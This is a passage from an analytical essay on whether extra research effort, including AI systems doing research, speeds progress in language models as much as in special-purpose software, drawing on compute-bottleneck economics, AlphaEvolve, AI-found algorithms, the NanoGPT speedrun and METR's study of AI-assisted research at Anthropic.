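Doubling both researchers and hardware then doubles the effective effort, but doubling only the researchers raises it by 26 percent. On fixed hardware, *r* falls to a third of its usual value, which would lower the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill found that all their estimates fell below 1 after this correction.

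Under that formula, enough extra researchers can still make up for any shortage of computers. There may instead be a ceiling. Economists often describe this possibility with another formula:

effective effort = (½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

When *ρ* is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. Suppose *ρ* is −0.2 and both inputs start at 1. A thousand times as many researchers would raise effective effort only about tenfold, and even an unlimited number could raise it no more than 32-fold (2<sup>5</sup>).

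Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that labour can replace computing power more easily in AI research than in the industries where economists have measured this. It concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power would matter only late in a period of rapid progress.

Forethought's longer report gives several reasons to think researchers could manage with fixed hardware. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less compute, so the same computers can run more of them. Researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on prompting and other methods that need little training. Small experiments can be informative too. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

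The main reply is that small experiments often mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, suggests that the methods that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and check.

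The transformer is a partial counterexample. Gundlach and colleagues could measure its growing advantage using very small models, so testing a new method at several small sizes may reveal a lot about how it will do at a large one. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the transformer had succeeded, while a researcher with a hundred untested ideas has to decide which ones to test at a large size.

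Ho and Whitfill describe earlier work which found that labour and computing power could replace each other when the analysts counted all computing power. The two became strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, when the analysts allowed for the need to run experiments close to the size of the largest models. I think this is the central disagreement, and neither side has direct evidence on how often a full-sized test is necessary.

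Forethought also noted that, as hardware grew, researchers kept reaching amounts of compute at which nobody had tried to develop methods before, and each new scale may have had its own easy improvements. On fixed hardware, they would run out of these, so Forethought lowered its estimate of *r* from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. This adjustment was again a judgement.

The best reason to expect a difference between general-purpose and special-purpose software is that their tests can differ greatly in how much time and computing they need. A programmer can test a new solver on real customers' problems in hours, and Stockfish's developers can learn a lot from very short chess games. A full-sized test of a new way to train a language model can take months and a large share of a company's computers. If the supply of computers is fixed, extra researchers should therefore be more useful in solvers and chess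 than in language models.

The contrast is only partial, because the Stockfish estimate measures effort by the number of tests, which use computing power as well as programmers' time. We can't infer from the 0.83 what would happen if twice as many programmers had to share the same testing machines. The need for computing power also comes from the size of the training run rather than the breadth of the software, so a special-purpose program that needed months of training would have the same problem.

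Ho and Whitfill proposed settling such questions with experiments. One could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much each group improves the software. Others could test how well methods carry over from small training runs to large ones, or how much progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since run the experiment on data with small models. Few organisations could afford to repeat it with the largest models.

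### Limits to dividing up the work

The formula also assumes that adding researchers always helps. Doubling their number multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right when the number of researchers is very large. A factory with twice as many workers and machines can at least make twice as much of the same product, but a second research team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing.

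Some steps must also happen in order. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers need to see one result before they can choose the next experiment. Extra computers let them run more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Trammell concludes that a field has a limit, at any given time, on how many researchers it can use productively. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise that limit, but people have to invent those tools too.

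In Trammell's model, effective effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. If so, the estimates of *r* may be correct for the past but a poor guide to what would happen after a sudden, enormous increase in effort. A field with an *r* above 1 might not keep accelerating if its coordination tools improved too slowly.

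The existing estimates can't test this, because most of them leave *λ* very uncertain. For computer vision, the median *λ* was 1.4 and the 90 percent interval ran from 0.3 to 6. A value above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. Trammell suggests giving the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

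Nothing in Trammell's argument is specific to general-purpose software. The limit may be lower for large language models because their training runs take so long, but nobody has measured it for either kind of software.

### Comparing the estimates

The two most direct comparisons give conflicting results. Ho and Whitfill estimated a higher *r* for language models than for image classifiers when they used papers to measure effort. Both estimates used the same method, and a finished image classifier is special-purpose, so the result counts against the claim that extra effort achieves less in general-purpose software.

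The other comparison is between OpenAI and the Stockfish project, with effort measured within each organisation. Dividing the growth rate of software progress by that of research effort gives 0.96 for OpenAI's language models and 2.4 for Stockfish. This supports the claim, but replacing the threefold rate of software progress with Ho's tenfold guess raises the OpenAI figure to 2.0, which removes most of the difference.

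The intervals for general-purpose and special-purpose software therefore overlap too much to show a difference. The OpenAI calculation allows values from 0.6 to 3.4 even if its figures for effort are exactly right, and the interval for linear programming alone covers nearly all of that range. Progress in language models could respond half or twice as strongly to extra effort as progress in solvers does, and these data would probably not show it. A better test would need a record for language models like the one for Stockfish, with many measurements of efficiency over time and the number of people and computers behind each one. AI companies could compile most of that from their own files.

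## What happens when AI systems do the improving

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, so they can add effort faster than they could by hiring. People also use these models to improve special-purpose programs. If general-purpose software is harder to speed up, the extra effort should improve language models less than it improves special-purpose programs. We can make only part of that comparison, because companies publish many of the routines and algorithms their AI systems find but keep most of their work on language models secret.

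### Faster routines inside a large program

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to improve other programs. A programmer gives it starting code and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each new version. The language models suggest changes, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also keeps a variety of programs rather than only the highest scorers.

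One of its targets was a kernel, a small routine that a chip runs over and over, which multiplies large tables of numbers when Google trains its Gemini models. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23 percent faster, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 percent. The gap is so large because the kernel takes up only a small share of the training time:

share × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so share ≈ 0.05

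Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only about 5 percent shorter. This is a real example of Hanson's module argument. The kernel was probably one of the better targets, since a DeepMind researcher told VentureBeat that the team looks for pieces where a speedup will have the most impact.

Halving Gemini's training time would take 69 savings of 1 percent, each applied to the time that remained. Language models have been doubling in efficiency about every eight months, so faster kernels alone could match that pace only if AlphaEvolve found about two such savings a week. Most estimates of software progress would also leave out this kind of gain, because AlphaEvolve's change mainly helped the chips perform the same operations faster.

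Other companies have found larger speedups in single routines. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that kernels written by Meta's AI system ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on real workloads. The system also cut development time from weeks to hours, and AlphaEvolve cut weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. The time saved may matter more for research than the faster kernels, because engineers can spend it on problems that nobody knows how to score.

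### New algorithms for old problems

In October 2026, AI systems solved several problems about algorithms that researchers had failed to solve for decades. One was 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for a list of *n* numbers. Another was all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook method for that takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for *n* points. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), computer scientists widely believed that nobody could lower either exponent.

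Anthropic's model Claude discovered a method that lowers both exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens it, reaching exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The method builds on a 1982 algorithm for multiplying tables of numbers. That algorithm computes every entry of the answer, but these problems need only a small share of them, so the new method skips the operations that contribute only to the rest. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic formulas, but those had failed.

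In practice, the new method saves almost nothing. For a list of a billion numbers, it divides the number of steps by

(10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>2 − 1.9992</sup> = 10<sup>0.0072</sup> ≈ 1.017

This saves about 1.6 percent. To halve the number of steps, the list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. For routes in a network of a million points, the saving is 0.7 percent.

Even these figures overstate the improvement, because such formulas leave out constant factors. If each step of the new method took 2 percent longer than a step of the old one, the new method would be slower on a list of a billion numbers. At that size, algorithms for the median problem in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by 28 percent a year.

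Other AI-found algorithms are even further from practical use. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is about a restricted form of the problem SAT solvers work on. Since 1999, many computer scientists had assumed that the worst cases take exponential time. Without any human input, Claude found a method that takes less than exponential time. But *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that the method is faster than trying every possibility only for formulas with more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables, so engineers will keep using ordinary SAT solvers. The website Big O Speedrun lists an AI-found improvement to whole-number multiplication that lowers one exponent by about 1.6 × 10<sup>−55</sup>.

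One idea can still improve many special-purpose programs at once. Computer scientists had already shown that a faster method for finding shortest paths would also speed up the solution of many other problems, including one that biologists solve to compare the structures of RNA molecules, so Claude's discovery improved the methods for all of them, at least in theory. This is a little like Yudkowsky's picture of a general mind in which one insight helps everywhere, although here the programs are separate and linked by mathematics.

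The new algorithms are strong evidence that AI systems can find ideas that experts missed, but they reveal little about how quickly the programs people use will improve.

### Training a small language model faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is a small version of the work of improving language models. Contestants compete to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to predict web text to a fixed standard as fast as possible on one machine with eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Training speed on the same hardware therefore rose at least 15-fold, doubling about every three months.

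Some of the gain came from using the chips better, so it isn't directly comparable with the eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues estimated. But people improving a language model in the contest have an exact score and a test that finishes in minutes, as chess programmers do. Progress was very fast under those conditions, which suggests that long, expensive tests may slow progress on language models more than the breadth of the software does, although a model this small can't reason about much.

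Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used 19 of the contest's improvements to test AI agents. Each agent started with the program behind one record and tried to match the next record. Some agents got no help. Others got hints, ranging from an outline of the new code to a short paper explaining the change. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

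share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record was 10 minutes, the new record was eight and the agent managed 9.5, it recovered 25 percent.

The agents struggled to match the human records, even with detailed hints. This was a poor result, because they mostly had to reproduce improvements that people had already discovered. However, the agents used models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI systems have since improved so much at programming and mathematics that the result is a poor guide to their current abilities.

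At three minutes a test, one machine can try 480 ideas a day. That speed would help developers of leading models only if ideas that work in a tiny model also work in a huge one. At least one idea from the contest did. Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, later helped researchers train much larger models.

Zhao and colleagues say only that some of the improvements carry over. A change designed for one machine's chips may be useless on another machine. The contest also ends when the model reaches a fixed error in predicting text, so contestants have no reason to keep a change that helps only in longer training runs. But in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the changes that mattered most were those whose benefits grew with scale.

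### Research inside AI companies

Studies of AI companies' own work avoid the problem of scale, but they are harder to interpret. OpenAI develops Codex, a tool that lets its models write software, in a public repository. Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes accepted there between April 2025 and June 2026. It took the middle estimate for each change, then added up the hours for each day that any of 41 core contributors worked.

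| Quarter | Working days in the data | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

If the estimates are roughly right, engineers without AI could not have produced the work in the last column, even by working around the clock. The increase from 2 to 8 percent is less precise than it looks, because the first figure covers only two days. The rise since the end of 2025 is based on more data. The three models' estimates ranked the changes by size in close to the same order but differed on how long they would take. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

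Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Suppose an engineer uses AI to add a feature that would have taken three days by hand, and nobody would have thought it worth that long. The method counts this as three days saved, although the feature may be worth only an hour or two of the engineer's time.

Codex is also the wrong kind of software for measuring progress in general reasoning, because its public code connects a language model to a programmer's files but doesn't include the model. The data therefore show that AI may be speeding up ordinary programming at an AI company, which would affect the company's language models only indirectly.

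A similar problem arises at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and other METR researchers disagree with the conclusion.

METR also tried to measure the effect on Anthropic's language models themselves. It spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR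 was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR measured the pace by how quickly scores rose on an index of many tests, rather than by compute efficiency. If this pace doubled, software's contribution could have more than doubled. Suppose compute and software each used to add one point a month, and compute still adds one. For the total to double from two points to four, software must now add three.

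Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The estimate is still the most direct evidence that extra effort from AI systems speeds up progress in general-purpose software. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, so any limit like the one Trammell described on how many researchers can usefully work at once may not apply yet. Nobody has done a similar study of a company that sells solvers or of the volunteers who improve chess engines. AI systems might have doubled the pace of progress there too, or sped it up much more.

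### Do gains on checkable tasks spread?

METR's estimate mostly covers tasks with clear answers. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed argues that rapid progress on such tasks won't quickly produce AI that is better than people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Reed thinks AI models become good at the things they get to practise. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Someone who reads everything written about a board game may still play it badly, and Reed says Claude can write persuasively about the card game Dominion without being very good at it.

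Reed argues that even if human or AI researchers invent methods that learn more from less data, those methods won't help when no relevant data exist. Reed doesn't expect simulations to fill the gap either, because an AI system that has never done a job can't tell whether its simulation of the job is realistic. Some information also doesn't exist until customers, voters or opponents respond to what the system does. Companies would therefore have to put AI to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, which would take years and a great deal of money.

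Reed cites SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems repair real software, as evidence that scores can mislead. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept. This is a serious problem even in programming, where answers are unusually easy to check. But the maintainers would accept the rest, so practising for the test may still produce a lot of useful ability.

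Reed named the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as someone who had held a similar view. Six months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel said he had changed his mind. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI systems could barely solve problems from high school contests, and two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts there is little evidence that AI can ask deep new questions or create new fields, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better. An AI system that tries thousands of combinations of existing ideas could therefore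 be very useful to them. Claude's work on 3SUM fits this description, because it combined known methods in a way that experts had come close to trying.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also argues that improvements to learning methods spread by themselves. Patel notes that researchers invented the transformer to translate text and then found that it could generate images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same methods later proved useful in many other areas.

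These examples only partly answer Reed. The transformer spread to new tasks because plenty of training data existed for each, such as translated documents and pictures. A better learning method might not teach a model to run a company, because companies produce much less usable data about their managers' decisions. Reasoning models are stronger evidence for Patel, although their gains have been much larger in mathematics than in creative writing.

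Patel has a separate answer to the shortage of data. Public collections of training text have improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and producing it artificially. Experts in machine learning can do this without knowing the subject of the text, so AI researchers might be able to automate it. This is plausible for text that already exists, but it doesn't help with Reed's harder cases, where nobody has recorded the work.

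A 2025 forum post, *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, offers another explanation for why AI improved so much at programming: companies concentrated on it because they wanted to automate their own research. From 2019 to 2023, training on more of the internet had improved nearly every ability at once. The post predicted that later methods would improve fewer abilities at once, because the abilities that models still lacked were more specialised and had less in common. On this view, developers will have to improve many abilities separately, which is close to Hanson's picture of a mind with many modules.

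Scores for mathematics and software engineering are a limited test of how widely gains spread. On the September 2026 index from Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If every improvement helped both subjects equally, the same model should lead in both.

The gaps are not trivial, since GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher overall than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But computers can check many answers in both subjects, so the scores can't show whether gains spread to work that is hard to check. They show only that progress can be uneven even between two subjects that suit AI well. Both models also do very well in both subjects, as one would expect if most gains were shared.

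Ege Erdil, who led the work on returns to research effort in chess engines and solvers, expects slower progress than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The other guest, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put that chance at more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

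Erdil's main doubt is about computing power and data rather than gaming the measures. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to keep making much better use of a fixed stock of both, so that each improvement leads to the next. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this would continue for long. So even if AI research is perfectly checkable, as Patel says, progress could still slow for lack of chips.

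Patel suggested measuring general ability by how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store. Even if that happens, the two could disagree about how much it matters, because most jobs don't have a score like a video game's.
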